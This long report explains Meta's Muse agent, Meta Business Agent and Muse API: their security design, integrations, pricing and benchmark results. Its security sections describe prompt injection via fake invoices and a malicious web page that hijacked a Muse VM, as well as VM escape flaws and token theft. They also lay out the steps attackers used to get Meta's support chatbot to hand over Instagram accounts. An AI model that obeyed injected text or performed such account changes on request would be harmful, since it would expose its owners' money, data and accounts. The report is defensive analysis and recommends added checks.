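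An overly broad permission would remove even this chance to notice. If the owner allowed Muse to pay all packaging invoices without asking, and Sentinel accepted that policy, Muse could pay the fake invoice overnight. The owner would first learn of the payment from the audit trail or the bank statement.

Damage can also occur inside a service that the owner has approved. Muse might be allowed to edit QuickBooks so that it can mark the invoice as paid. The same permission could let it mark the wrong invoice, or overwrite a supplier's bank details while following a hidden instruction. Sentinel would have no basis for blocking these edits unless its policies distinguish between kinds of edits, because each is a request from an authorised program to an authorised service. An attacker could also have Muse copy confidential figures into an approved document-sharing service, in a folder that outsiders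 can open.

Muse can make such changes quickly. When Columbus's publication, VentureBeat, connected Muse to a live Google Sheet in a test, it added a row of data in nine seconds, as the testers had asked, and nothing went wrong. That speed suggests that an owner will often discover a bad edit only after Muse has made it. The best remedy is to set limits in the connected service. Besides giving Muse read-only access, a company can keep a history that lets it reverse changes, or require a second person to approve new bank details.

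### Flaws that employees and outsiders found

Sheasha acknowledged that Meta's staff had been using Muse since early 2026, and that letting it run unattended in their inboxes and calendars "didn't always work out as planned". Mathrubhumi reported that prompt injection occasionally got past Muse's guardrails in tests before the launch. Sheasha's post also acknowledges that Muse "can and will still make mistakes".

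*Meta Rushed to Fix Muse ‘VM Escape’ Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026), published a month after the launch, drew on internal documents and an anonymous source at Meta. It reported that engineers had found several flaws that could let someone break out of a Muse virtual machine. At least one could have let an ordinary user reach sensitive internal databases at Meta. The problem reached Zuckerberg, and several teams worked nights and weekends to fix it.

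The teams reduced what the agents could reach and restricted where the host machines could connect. Three Meta executives said in an internal post that this work began on 27 August, less than two weeks before Muse went on sale to the public, and lasted a "handful of weeks and weekends". Some of the hardening therefore seems to have continued after the launch, although engineers had found these flaws beforehand.

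Koebler's source said managers had pressed for quick fixes that would not delay the launch, which led to "half-baked protections". The source also said many senior engineers thought a massive data breach was inevitable. The documents support the source's account of the flaws and the rush, but the prediction of a breach rests on one person's report of what colleagues believe. Koebler noted that a late security push is not unusual for a major product. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company was proud of its work to make Muse "safe, secure and private".

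Outside researchers have found further problems since the launch:

- **The Mac app.** On 21 September, the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already on a user's Mac could capture the token that controls Muse. Meta removed the setting responsible within a day, and Wardle confirmed the fix. Singleton stressed that an attacker could not exploit the flaw remotely on its own. Wardle replied that an attacker might trick a user into running the necessary command.
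- **Access to a virtual machine.** Reuters' *Meta bolsters Muse safety warning after security vulnerability found, The Information reports* (2026) described a flaw that could have exposed one user's emails and files. A researcher reported it through Meta's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Meta first gave it the third-highest of five severity levels, and decided to add a clearer safety warning to Muse.
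- **Shared conversations.** Ofonagoro (2026), in *One DNS Query Revealed 6,800 Meta Muse Chat Links*, put the number of chat links exposed in October at more than 6,800. No one had to break into a virtual machine, because users had created the links themselves.
- **A malicious web page.** In November, the security company NebuSec showed that a page opened by Muse could take a user's conversations and memories without triggering an approval request, and that an attacker could go on to control the whole virtual machine, as The Hacker News' *A Single Malicious Webpage Let Researchers Hijack Meta Muse* (2026) reported.

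NebuSec's test is the most informative about the design. The researchers reached both Sentinel and the stored credentials, which Meta had placed outside the agent's cell to protect them from such an attack. They did not reach the physical server or any other user's machine, so the separation failed only within one account. That failure could still be a disaster for a small business, because its accounts are all connected to one Muse.

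NebuSec carried out the attack in a laboratory and says Muse's team fixed all the flaws before NebuSec published the results. Meta had not publicly confirmed this when The Hacker News reported on the work.

The Mac flaw points to another weakness, which is that Sentinel treats instructions from the owner's app as the owner's wishes. Someone who obtains the app's token can therefore direct the agent without fooling the model. The Mac app can also read local files, messages and notes if the user allows it. A company that lets staff use Muse should therefore keep their computers as secure as the accounts connected to Muse.

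To encourage more tests of this kind, Meta opened the Muse bug bounty programme to everyone on launch day. It pays up to $130,000 for a prompt injection that affects one user and up to $300,000 for the most serious flaws, such as an escape from the virtual machine. The rewards give researchers a good reason to report flaws instead of selling them, but the programme can't measure how many flaws remain.

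### What Meta itself can reach

All these barriers are meant to stop attackers, other users and the agent. Singleton has acknowledged that Meta itself could still technically access users' Muse data, although company policy forbids it.

Meta runs the physical servers and the software that creates the virtual machines. Whoever controls that software can normally copy a virtual machine's storage or read its memory while it runs. Encrypting the storage makes no difference if Meta also holds the key. Some data leaves the virtual machine anyway, because the language model needs it and because Meta collects technical data about how the service is running. Meta may also train its models on users' interactions unless the users opt out.

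A policy can be a serious safeguard if the company restricts which employees have access, records what they do and punishes misuse, but customers cannot check any of this from outside. A court could also order Meta to hand over data it can read. Gear Live doubts that Meta should be trusted, citing the $5 billion penalty the US Federal Trade Commission imposed on it in 2019 for privacy violations and Meta's discovery that year that it had stored users' passwords in readable form. A law firm or medical practice, which may have a legal duty to keep client information secret, would need stronger protection than a policy.

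### Muse Confidential VM

In September, Meta promised to address this "later this year" with Muse Confidential VM. It would encrypt the whole virtual machine, including the user's data and conversations, with a key only the user holds. As of early December 2026, Meta does not appear to have launched it.

Encryption alone would not be enough, because a computer has to decrypt data to work on it. Muse works while its owner is asleep, so the key or the decrypted data must be available on a server in Meta's data centre. The usual solution is a trusted execution environment, a protected area that a processor creates and keeps encrypted even from the server's operator. The processor computes a digital fingerprint of the software that starts inside this area and signs a report containing it. In a check called remote attestation, the user's phone compares the report with a list of approved software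 and sends the key only if they match.

Meta has already used this technique in WhatsApp. Its Private Inference system lets an AI model summarise encrypted messages in a protected environment that Meta is not supposed to be able to read. The security company Trail of Bits audited the system before its launch and found flaws that would have broken that protection.

In one of them, the protected machine loaded some of its settings after the processor had measured the software. A malicious insider at Meta could have used those settings to make the machine run extra code that copied people's messages, and the fingerprint would still have matched. In another, nothing in the signed report proved that it was recent. An attacker who had broken into one protected machine and stolen its keys could have kept presenting an old report to users' phones as new. Meta fixed both flaws.

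The encryption itself worked in both cases, but the promise failed because of details around it, such as the order in which a machine loads its files. Muse would be harder to protect than a summary feature because WhatsApp's system handles a short, well-defined job, while Muse installs software, writes its own tools and keeps data for months. The fingerprint can cover the software that Meta supplies but not every program that Muse writes afterwards, so Sentinel and the cell would still have to contain those programs.

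Another difficulty is that the language model currently runs outside the user's virtual machine. Text that Muse sends to the model would be readable on those servers unless Meta protects them in the same way. Meta's promise covers conversations with Muse, which implies that it intends to protect the model servers too, but it has not yet shown how. Before trusting the new version with confidential work, a company should look for an independent audit that covers the model servers and a way to check that the software now running is what the auditors examined.

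Confidential VM would also leave the risk of prompt injection largely unchanged. If a fake invoice misleads Muse inside an encrypted machine, Muse can still request the payment and the owner can still approve it. Services such as Shopify and Gmail would still see whatever Muse sends them. If only the user holds the key and then loses it, Meta may be unable to recover the data, so a business would need a safe copy of the key that does not depend on one person's phone.

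## How Meta Business Agent deals with customers

Unlike Muse, which takes instructions from its owner, Meta Business Agent takes requests from a company's customers, usually with no employee watching. The company therefore has to decide in advance what the agent may tell customers and do for them.

### Two versions with one name

A small firm doesn't need a programmer to turn on the agent inside Meta's own apps or to manage it. Meta (2026) launched the agent on 3 June and promised that setup would take minutes. According to Search Engine Land, the main controls let the owner write instructions about tone, choose when the agent is active, watch conversations as they happen and assign a chat to a person.

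Meta Business Agent Platform, which launched on 1 July, is for larger companies. Their programmers set up the agent through APIs and connect it to their company's systems. Some do this through a partner such as 360dialog, which sells access to WhatsApp's business tools and publishes instructions for the platform. According to Meta's platform overview (2026), a phone number run from the WhatsApp Business app is not eligible, so a firm switching from the other version would first have to move its number to the interface that larger companies use.

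The agent's predecessor was Business AI. Neowin's *Meta rolls out Meta Business Agent globally on WhatsApp, Instagram, and Messenger* traces it to a free test that began in India, Mexico and Brazil in October 2024. Retail Dive reported that Meta offered Business AI to eligible businesses in the United States a year later. That version recommended products in ads, in message threads and on a company's website, and learned about the company from its posts, ad campaigns and site.

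### From a question to a sale

Suppose the candle shop from the earlier examples now uses the platform on WhatsApp, and also runs candle-making classes. Before the agent can answer anyone, the shop has to give it information. 360dialog's *3. Configure your Agent* lists the sources:

- six fixed fields for basic facts, such as the returns policy and delivery terms
- pairs of frequently asked questions and answers
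- uploaded documents
- web pages, which the agent reads and extracts information from

The agent is worse at picking the right answer when it has more than a few hundred questions and answers to choose from. It also can't read CSV spreadsheets or tables inside PDFs, so if a shop uploads its price list in either format, the agent may not be able to tell customers the prices.

Suppose a customer asks a shop which candles have only a faint scent, because she wants one for her mother. Her message opens a 24-hour window in which the shop can reply freely. The agent first works out which of the shop's written instructions apply. One might be to ask about the budget before suggesting a gift. It then sends a row of two to ten product cards, each with a picture and a button that can open the product page or keep the customer in the chat.

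A customer picks a candle and asks whether it will arrive by Friday. The delivery times are in the shop's information, but the stock level is in Shopify, so the agent sends Shopify a request and waits for the reply. She also wants a place in Saturday's class. The agent checks the booking calendar, offers her a time and enters the booking once she agrees.

Payment depends more on what the shop has built. Meta advertises checkout inside the chat, and Sem Parar, a Brazilian company that handles road tolls, takes payments there through Pix, Brazil's instant payment system. 360dialog's documentation lists message types for link buttons and forms but none specifically for payment, so the candle shop would probably send a link to its ordinary checkout.

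When the agent passes a chat to an employee, for example because the customer's card has expired, it sends a notice that the shop wrote beforehand and then stops answering. 360dialog's *Known limitations*, a list of problems its staff found in testing (last reviewed on 10 November 2026), warns that the customer gets no reply if nobody picks up the chat. This is a serious gap for a shop that uses the agent mainly at night. The notice should at least tell the customer when someone will be back.

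The employee sorts out the payment and the shop sends an order confirmation. If the employee then hands the chat back, the agent no longer has the earlier conversation, so it may ask the customer which candle she wanted even though she has just paid for it.

The same list includes limits on some of Meta's other promises. Meta said the agent would respond in customers' local languages, but 360dialog found that it doesn't always, and the handover notice is the same for everyone. The agent can read photographs and transcripts of voice notes, but not videos or documents, so a customer who sends a PDF receipt with a complaint would have to describe or photograph it.

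### Summaries and other help for staff

The agent can also report on the chats it handles. Meta's launch notice describes a morning briefing that summarises chats the owner missed overnight and offers insights into them. An owner with 40 new messages could use it to find the few that need a reply from a person. Meta gave the briefing to a limited number of businesses at first and opened a waiting list for others.

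Meta also said the agent would eventually help run a firm's daily operations. It would do market research, offer insights about products, connect to calendar tools and report on competitors. Meta set no date for these functions, and there is no clear evidence that it had released them by early December 2026. Muse already does some similar work for owners, using the accounts they connect.

Gleit, Meta's head of product, wants to bring such tools together. She told Paul that small businesses most often ask for one place that does everything. In June, Meta had several separate agents, including an assistant for advertisers and a support chatbot for users of its apps.

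### Connecting the agent to a company's systems

Links to Shopify, Zendesk and other outside systems let the platform carry out tasks as well as answer questions. In the method that 360dialog documents, a programmer first registers a connector, giving the other system's address and a way to log in. The programmer then adds tools, each for one operation, such as finding an order in Shopify or opening a complaint in Zendesk. The model uses a short description of each tool to decide when to use it.

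If one tool is described as "handles orders" and another as "manages purchases", the model may choose the wrong one. According to 360dialog, vague descriptions are the most common reason that an agent calls a tool at the wrong moment or fails to call it.

Meta advertises hundreds of available systems, but a company with its own order database will probably still need to do some programming. As of November, the platform did not support the Model Context Protocol, although Meta listed it as a planned feature. Companies may eventually be able to link their existing customer service agents from other suppliers to Meta's, an option Meta described in July as "coming soon."

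Meta also offers to send its own engineers to work inside a customer's company, where they write custom code and help overcome internal disagreements about adopting AI. They belong to Enterprise Solutions, which Gleit oversees and which Meta announced as part of a company-wide reorganisation around AI. In June the team worked mainly on business agents, though it was also developing agents for companies' internal work. Meta has not said how many engineers are involved or what their help costs. The offer is most useful to companies with old or unusual systems, because connecting the agent to those systems is often harder than writing its instructions.

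### Rules and guardrails

A company writes most of its rules for the agent in ordinary language. 360dialog calls them skills, and Meta now calls them agent instructions. Each has a description of when it applies and up to 20,000 characters of text. A company might write that the agent must never invent a price and must pass injury complaints to a human.

Meta automatically checks each instruction before the agent can use it. If an instruction fails, the platform saves it but never applies it, so a programmer who doesn't check its status may believe it is working. The check most often rejects text that refers to sensitive personal data, such as dates of birth. Instructions can also conflict with each other. For example, if two are both written to take priority when a customer asks for a refund, the agent may reply twice or give inconsistent answers.

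A written instruction influences the model but doesn't guarantee what it will do, so a persistent customer might still talk the agent into offering a discount that the shop has forbidden. As with Muse, the software around the model sets firmer limits. If the agent has no tool for issuing refunds, it can't issue one, whatever the customer writes. If the shop's own system rejects any discount above 10%, the agent can't apply a 50% discount, but it can still promise one in writing, and the shop then has to deal with an angry customer.

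### Testing and measurement

A programmer can send the agent test messages before any customer reaches it. The platform returns the agent's reply, or the reason it handed over the conversation or stayed silent. The programmer can also see which tools the agent called and what those tools returned. 360dialog's *4. Test your Agent* advises trying to break the agent with questions it can't answer, requests to ignore its instructions, long conversations and failures in the company's own systems. Companies can save such tests as scored cases and rerun them after every change.

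The next stage uses real customers. 360dialog's *5. Go live* recommends switching the agent on first for a short list of approved customers, while everyone else is served as before. The list holds only 20 entries per phone number, which is enough to find obvious faults but not rare ones. If the agent gives a harmful answer in one conversation out of 100, there is an 82% chance that 20 test conversations won't include one. The scored tests are more useful for finding such errors because a company can run hundreds of them.

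After the full launch, a company can narrow the audience again or switch the agent off without losing its settings, according to 360dialog's *6. Roll out to everyone*. The company can also see how many messages the agent sent, how many tokens Meta billed and what they cost. A spending budget caps the tokens the agent uses, although Meta counts these differently on the invoice. To find out whether the answers were right and whether the customer would have bought anyway, the company has to read a sample of chats and compare them with its sales records, because none of these figures measures either.

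### Availability and prices

The two versions differed in early December 2026 as follows:

| | Agent inside Meta's apps | Meta Business Agent Platform |
|---|---|---|
| Apps | WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram | WhatsApp, with Messenger and Instagram less clear |
| Countries | Global launch from June 2026 | Depends on where the business is based |
| Price | Free to start, with paid subscriptions promised | $2 per million tokens, or about 4 to 5 cents per message |

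Meta announced the small-business version as a global launch, but it reached some places later. India TV News' *WhatsApp launches Meta Business Agent in India* (2026) reported its arrival in India on 8 July. Meta said in June that paid subscriptions would follow within months. It does not appear to have published prices, so a shop that builds its customer service around the free agent doesn't know what it will pay later.

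The platform opened in Brazil first and in the European Union in mid-July. The regional limits seem to have ended since then, but in November 360dialog still described the product as in early access. 360dialog's *Meta Business Agent complete guide for WhatsApp API users* notes that Meta publishes no list of eligible countries, so a company has to check whether its own number is eligible. Meta's launch notice said the platform supported Messenger and Instagram, while its July overview describes only WhatsApp.

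Meta excludes some kinds of business: finance, government, health, alcohol, gambling, over-the-counter drugs and matrimony services. This is hard to reconcile with *Beyond chatbots*, Meta's marketing report from July 2026, which describes the platform's controls as "built for regulated industries" and presents Sem Parar as a financial services customer. Meta may have made an exception, or Sem Parar may have registered under another category. A bank or clinic would do well to confirm with Meta that it is eligible before spending money on a project.

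Meta has charged for the platform since 1 August. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) estimates that one message uses 20,000 to 25,000 tokens. A reply of a few sentences contains perhaps 100 tokens, so nearly all of the cost must come from what the model reads, such as the instructions, the shop's information and the conversation so far. In Meta's examples, a simple enquiry about opening hours takes four replies and costs 16 to 20 cents, and help with a difficult assembly step takes ten replies and costs 40 to 50 cents.

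The candle customer also received about four replies from the agent, so her conversation would cost the shop 16 to 20 cents, plus any charge for the order confirmation. That is little on a $36 order, but most people who ask a question don't buy, and the shop pays for their conversations too. If one conversation in eight ended in a sale, the agent would cost $1.28 to $1.60 per sale.

Since 1 October Meta has also charged for replies from employees or another company's AI, after the first 1,000 a month for each phone number. A small shop whose staff send 30 replies a day would stay under that limit. Messages from Meta's agent have no free allowance, even when the customer arrived through an ad.

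Meta argues that its agent is cheaper than the alternatives. For customers in Brazil, it estimates that a rival's advanced AI costs nearly 10 cents per message, including delivery. Meta's explanation of the price changes (2026) also gives a figure of about 2.7 cents for simpler AI, but Meta left that option out of the comparison on its main pricing page. A shop that mostly gets questions about opening hours may not need advanced AI.

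Meta also decides which rivals may use WhatsApp and what they pay to deliver messages. PPC Land's *Meta Business Agent brings AI customer service to WhatsApp globally* reports that in January 2026 Meta banned outside AI chatbots from WhatsApp's business interface, blocking tools from OpenAI, Perplexity and Microsoft. The ban evidently does not cover a company's own customer service bot, since Meta still publishes a price for the messages such bots send.

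Meta changes these prices only on the first day of a quarter, so the December rate should last at least until 1 January 2027.

### How many businesses use it, and with what results

At the launch on 3 June 2026, Meta said that more than one million businesses were already using a Meta Business Agent on WhatsApp and Messenger. Paul reported that these businesses were using earlier versions of the chatbot, and Neowin linked the figure to the free Business AI test. *Beyond chatbots* says the figure counts businesses whose chatbots deal with customers each week. It can't measure demand for the new product, which had only just come out.

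The figure therefore shows that many firms were willing to let a free chatbot answer their messages, but not how many let the new agent take bookings or close sales, or how many would pay for it. Meta does not appear to have published a newer count, or a separate one for the platform.

The available results come from Meta's own case studies in *Beyond chatbots*. Meta notes there that the companies reported the results themselves and that other companies should expect different ones.

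Movida, a car rental company, reported the most impressive result. In the fourth week of a test, 14.9% of conversations led to a booking or other conversion, up from Movida's previous best of 9.7%. Movida attributed this 54% increase to the agent. But Meta doesn't describe a control group of similar customers who used the old system that week, so a holiday, a price cut or a different mix of customers could also have raised the rate. Meta doesn't give results for the other weeks.

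Movida also reported that the agent resolved 85% of conversations without help from staff. This would save a lot of labour if those customers got what they wanted. But some may have given up, and the 85% would include them if Movida counts every chat not handed to staff as resolved.

**Sem Parar** reported that 70% of drivers who started a Pix payment in the chat completed it. Across all sessions, 13% went from a question to a payment. The 13% figure is more useful to a company planning its budget because it includes people who never tried to pay. Neither figure is compared with results from Sem Parar's website or its earlier service, so they don't show whether the chat improved on them.

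**Trendyol**, an online retailer, used Meta Business Agent and marketing messages to reach more than 123,000 customers in one week. The agent recommended products in 13% of conversations, and its median response time was under seven seconds. Trendyol gave no sales figure.

A company could get better evidence by assigning customers at random to the agent or to its existing service for a few weeks, then comparing sales, refunds and complaints. No one appears to have published an independent test of this kind as of early December 2026.

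### The Instagram account takeovers

The clearest failure of a Meta customer service agent involved a different product, Meta's own AI support assistant, which Meta used to help people who were locked out of Instagram. Meta had promoted the assistant in March 2026 as a way to prevent account takeovers, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta AI product marketed as boosting support and safety*. Attackers then used the assistant to take over accounts.

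Krebs on Security (2026) described the method from a video that hackers had posted. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises an internet connection's location, to appear near the victim's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link the account to a new email address. The assistant sent that address a code, which the attacker could use to set a new password. The hackers said the method failed on accounts that required a second proof of identity, such as a code sent by text message.

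The hacked Instagram accounts included those of the Obama White House and a senior US Space Force official. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* give the total number of people affected as 20,225. Citing the same filing, Whittaker (2026) reported in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* that the attacks began around 17 April. Meta discovered the flaw on 31 May, according to its *Incident Notification* (2026) to Nebraska's attorney general. That was about six weeks after the attacks began, and the same day that instructions for using the flaw spread on Telegram.

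Paul asked Gleit about the case at the launch of Business Agent. "It wasn't the agent," she replied. She said a separate technical check had a bug, which people discovered because they were using the agent. According to Meta's later breach notice, the system should have compared the new email address with the one on the account and rejected the request if they differed. Because of a bug in another part of the code, it sent the password reset to the new address. Meta wrote that the chatbot itself "worked properly and functioned as intended".

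This explanation is plausible and fits the attack, which succeeded with a plain request rather than a clever argument or hidden instructions. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, drew a different lesson, telling Krebs on Security that chatbots are as open to persuasion and trickery as human support staff. That danger is real, but by Meta's account, even a model that could not be persuaded would have made the same mistake if it relied on the same check.

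Gleit's answer is less convincing as a defence of the product. Meta connected the assistant to a function that could give away an account, and relied on a check that didn't work. The assistant let anyone reach that function by typing a request. Dan Moore of FusionAuth, which sells identity software, told CPO Magazine that deciding what an agent may do is harder than confirming who a user is. Moore's company profits from such worries, but Meta's response supports his point. Meta disabled the chatbot, removed the code that allowed it to reset accounts, and began checking its other chatbots for similar problems.

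Muse can ask its owner to approve a risky action. For an agent on Meta Business Agent Platform, asking the customer adds no protection because the customer may be the attacker, so the company's own systems or an employee must check the action.

One of 360dialog's sample tools looks up an order by its number without requiring the customer to log in. If the candle shop copied it without adding a check, anyone who guessed an order number could see when and where a parcel was due. As a partial solution, the platform can automatically add the customer's WhatsApp number to the request, so the model doesn't have to rely on what the customer says. The shop's system can then refuse to show an order that belongs to a different phone number.

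Changing the delivery address needs a stricter check, since a thief could use it to redirect the parcel. The shop could send a confirmation code to the email address already on the order, never to a new one supplied in the chat. It could also let the agent collect the request and have an employee make the change.

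## The Muse API: models, interfaces and prices

A company that wants more control than Muse or Meta Business Agent allows can build its own software on the Muse API.

Meta opened the Muse API in July 2026, under the name Meta Model API, alongside the model described in Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. It is the only API among the products on the developer site, where Meta describes it as "direct, self-serve and affordable access to Muse Spark". In September Meta still labelled the service a public preview, a stage at which suppliers often change features and limits.

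### What happens in a call

Suppose the candle shop receives invoices from suppliers as PDFs and wants software that checks each one against the original order. A single check would go like this:

1. The shop's program sends Meta a request. It contains a secret key that identifies the shop's account, the name of a model, the instructions, the invoice and a list of tools. One tool, which the shop's programmer wrote, finds an order by its number.
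2. The model reads the invoice. It has no access to the shop's records, so it replies with the name of the tool and the order number it needs.
3. The shop's program looks up the order and sends a second request with everything so far plus the result. If the invoice covers three orders, the model can ask for all three at once, a feature that Meta calls parallel tool calls.
4. The model returns its answer. The programmer can fix the form of this answer in advance, with fields for the supplier, the amount and whether the invoice matches.

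The last feature, structured output, makes the answer easy for the shop's accounting software to use. It ensures that the right field contains an amount, but the amount can still be wrong.

Meta charges for the tokens in every request and reply. Suppose the first request contains 4,000 tokens and the reply contains 300. The second request repeats the 4,000 tokens and adds 500 more, and the final answer contains 200. At the standard price of Muse Spark 1.3, the two requests and replies together cost about 1.3 cents.

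Caching can reduce this cost. When a request begins with the same text as an earlier one, Meta automatically charges $0.15 per million tokens for the repeated part instead of $1.25, according to eesel AI's *Meta Muse Spark 1.1 pricing*. That would bring the invoice check down to about 0.8 cents. The saving is larger for an agent that works through 50 steps, because it resends its instructions and earlier results at each step. Programmers can increase the saving by putting fixed instructions first and changing material last.

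Before it answers, the model usually generates reasoning tokens to work through the problem. Meta charges for these as output, even if the customer never sees them. Web searches cost $2.50 per 1,000, on top of the charge for tokens.

### Switching from OpenAI or Anthropic

Meta accepts requests in three formats that its rivals' customers already use: OpenAI's Responses and Chat Completions, and Anthropic's Messages. Each supplier's format has its own names for the instructions, the tools and the parts of the reply. The models and the price per token are the same in all three formats, but only Responses offers the full set of features for agents.

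A company that uses OpenAI's programming library can therefore keep it and, in simple cases, change only the address, key and model name, as Meta's own sample code does. It can also use intermediaries such as OpenRouter and LiteLLM, which pass requests to many suppliers. The Muse models have also been available on Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud since November, according to TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026). A large company may find it easier to add Meta's models to an existing cloud contract than to approve a new supplier.

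Changing the API address is quick, but instructions that a team refined on one model may work less well on another. The new model may also choose different tools or use more tokens for the same job. Before switching, the shop should run a few hundred old invoices through both models and compare the errors and costs. The same compatibility also makes it easy to leave Meta later, which gives the shop some protection if Meta raises its prices or loses interest in business customers.

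A company can also use a Muse model without sending anything to Meta. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced a version that anyone can download as weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Several hosting companies sell access to it, and Meta says it runs on two Mac Studio computers with up to 512 GB of memory each. Running it in-house could suit a firm with confidential records and staff who can maintain the machines. Meta's licence lets many developers use the model for free but limits commercial use, so a firm should read it before building on the model.

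### Models, limits and prices

LLM Reference's *Meta Model API* has the latest dated price check, from 10 November 2026, and lists seven models. Three are versions of Muse Spark at the standard price. Two of these are listed again on Contributor terms, which give a large discount in return for permission to train on the customer's content. The others are Muse Ember, which is small and cheap, and Muse Wonder, Meta's most capable model on the API. Meta does not appear to have changed these prices by early December.

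| Model | Released in 2026 | Input, per million tokens | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember, prompts up to 200,000 tokens | 9 November | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 |
| Muse Ember, longer prompts | 9 November | $0.30 | $0.012 | $1.50 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 2 September | $1.25 | $0.15 | $4.25 |
| Muse Spark 1.3, Contributor terms | 2 September | $0.10 | $0.002 | $0.20 |
| Muse Wonder | 12 October | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 |

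Muse Spark 1.1 and 1.2 cost the same as 1.3 and are useful mainly to companies that have already tested their software with them. Meta also sells two specialised models, Muse Image at $0.01 per picture and Muse Voice Transcribe at $0.18 per hour of speech. Muse Wonder Full, a stronger version of Wonder, is available only to Muse Code subscribers, not through the API.

The *Models* page in Meta's developer documentation lists text, images, video, audio and PDFs as inputs for Muse Spark, which outputs text. Ember and Wonder accept the same types of input.

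**Context length** is the most text a model can handle at once. All the models in the table can handle about a million tokens, enough for about 260 documents of 4,000 tokens each. Muse Spark costs the same per token however long the prompt is. Ember's higher price seems to apply to the whole prompt once it passes 200,000 tokens. If so, a prompt of 200,000 tokens costs 2 cents and one of 210,000 costs 6.3 cents, so splitting long files can save money.

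**Reasoning settings.** Programmers can choose how much a model reasons before it answers. Finding a contradiction between two contract clauses, for example, may take much more reasoning than reading a date from an invoice. For Muse Spark 1.1, the model catalogue Sim lists five settings, from "minimal" to "xhigh". Meta planned to add "max" to version 1.3 after more safety testing, and Ember already has that setting.

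**Rate limits.** LiteLLM's *Day 0 support* gives a limit of 3,000 requests a minute for Muse Spark 1.3, or 100 on Contributor terms. The limit applies to a whole team, so creating more keys doesn't raise it. These figures are only for Muse Spark, so a company that plans to use Ember or Wonder heavily should check the limits in its own account.

Meta appears to offer no batch discount, which some suppliers give for work that can wait a few hours. It requires no minimum spend, and new accounts get $20 of free credit, enough for a serious trial.

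### Uses inside a company

**Document processing** is the easiest use to start with. The program sends one document at a time, and the model extracts fields, assigns a category or compares the text with a policy. In Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026), the file storage company Box reports that Ember can score a contract clause by clause against a company's negotiating rules and give it the right overall risk rating. Box also used Ember to screen job candidates. Meta chose which partners to quote, so their praise is weak evidence. Screening candidates is much riskier than reading invoices, since a rejected applicant may never learn that the model was wrong.

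**Search over company records** takes more work, because Meta's built-in search covers the web but not a company's files. The company has to build an index of its records, find the few that seem relevant to each question and include them in the request. It could instead send all its records, if they fit, but filling Muse Spark's million-token context costs about $1.31 per question, or 16 cents if the whole text is cached. Sending ten 4,000-token documents costs 5 cents.

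The program should also check that the company's permissions allow an employee to see records from the index before it sends them to the model. If a request includes the payroll file, the model may quote salaries to whoever asked the question.

**Custom agents** combine the model with tools that make changes, such as updating an order or sending a refund. The company has to write the harness, which runs the tools, stops an agent that keeps repeating the same steps, and records each action. Meta trained Muse Spark 1.3 to ask when a request is unclear and to confirm before it does anything consequential, according to *Introducing Muse Spark 1.3* (2026). As with Meta Business Agent, firm limits belong in the company's software, such as a refund program that won't pay more than $100 until a manager approves.

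The company also needs staff to maintain what it builds. Someone has to keep a set of test cases, rerun them when Meta releases a new model and handle failed requests. A small firm without a programmer would probably do better with Muse or a finished product from another supplier.

### The cost of processing 10,000 documents

Suppose a company wants to extract the main terms from 10,000 contracts. Each contract and its instructions take 4,000 tokens, and each answer takes 500. That makes 40 million input tokens and 5 million output tokens. At Muse Spark 1.3's standard price, the input costs $50 and the output $21.25.

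If the model also generates 2,000 reasoning tokens per contract, they add $85 and more than double the bill. The table shows the cost of the same job on each model, assuming they all use the same number of tokens.

| Model | Input | Answers | Reasoning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3, Contributor terms | $4.00 | $1.00 | $4.00 | $9.00 |
| Muse Ember | $4.00 | $2.50 | $10.00 | $16.50 |
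| Muse Spark 1.3 | $50.00 | $21.25 | $85.00 | $156.25 |
| Muse Wonder | $160.00 | $100.00 | $400.00 | $660.00 |

If 1,000 of the 4,000 input tokens are instructions that never change, caching them would cut Muse Spark's bill by up to another $11.

Contributor terms cut the Muse Spark bill by 94%, but a company may have promised to keep its contracts confidential. At one request per contract, the rate limit would also make the job take at least 100 minutes, compared with less than four on standard terms. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* quotes Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, as saying that a "meaningful double digit" percentage of coders had chosen the discount, but that was before Ember gave them a cheap alternative. Ember's API name lacks the "contributor" label, so it is probably on standard terms, which rule out training on the customer's content. If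 the company confirms this, it can use Ember to keep the contracts out of training for an extra $7.50.

A company can also combine models. Processing all the contracts with Ember and sending the hardest 5% to Wonder would cost about $50 in total. The program would need a way to pick out the hard ones, such as flagging contracts where two runs of Ember give different answers.

Checking the results will often cost more than the model. If staff review 500 of the contracts at two minutes each, the work takes almost 17 hours and costs about $500 at $30 an hour. A more accurate model that cut the number needing review from 500 to 300 would save $200, more than the entire Muse Spark bill. The company should therefore compare error rates on its own documents before it compares prices.

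These prices may also reflect Meta's strategy more than its costs. *Meta Sparks A Price War* reported in July that Zuckerberg called other labs' pricing "very extreme". Advertising revenue also allows Meta to sell its models cheaply while it looks for customers. Meta priced Wonder less aggressively. SnipVote's *Meta releases its first frontier model, Muse Wonder* (2026), an AI-written summary of a TechCrunch report, puts its price in line with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

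### Scores, speed and cost against rivals

Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, combines many test results into its Intelligence Index and measures what each task costs. Cost per task is a better guide than the price list, because a model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it uses many tokens.

The table compares Ember with two small models from rivals, all at maximum reasoning. The figures come from Meta's launch post, which takes the index and cost figures from Artificial Analysis.

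| Test | What it measures | Muse Ember | Claude Haiku 5.5 | GPT-6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | General ability across many tests | 36 | 36 | 28 |
| Cost per index task | Price of the tokens used | $0.14 | $0.41 | $0.15 |
| AutomationBench | Business workflows from start to finish | 37.8 | 13.9 | 20.2 |
| GDP.pdf | Professional work with long documents | 22.8 | 20.8 | 22.8 |
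| OSWorld 2.1 | Desktop computer tasks, with no credit for partial success | 33.8 | 27.8 | 17.0 |

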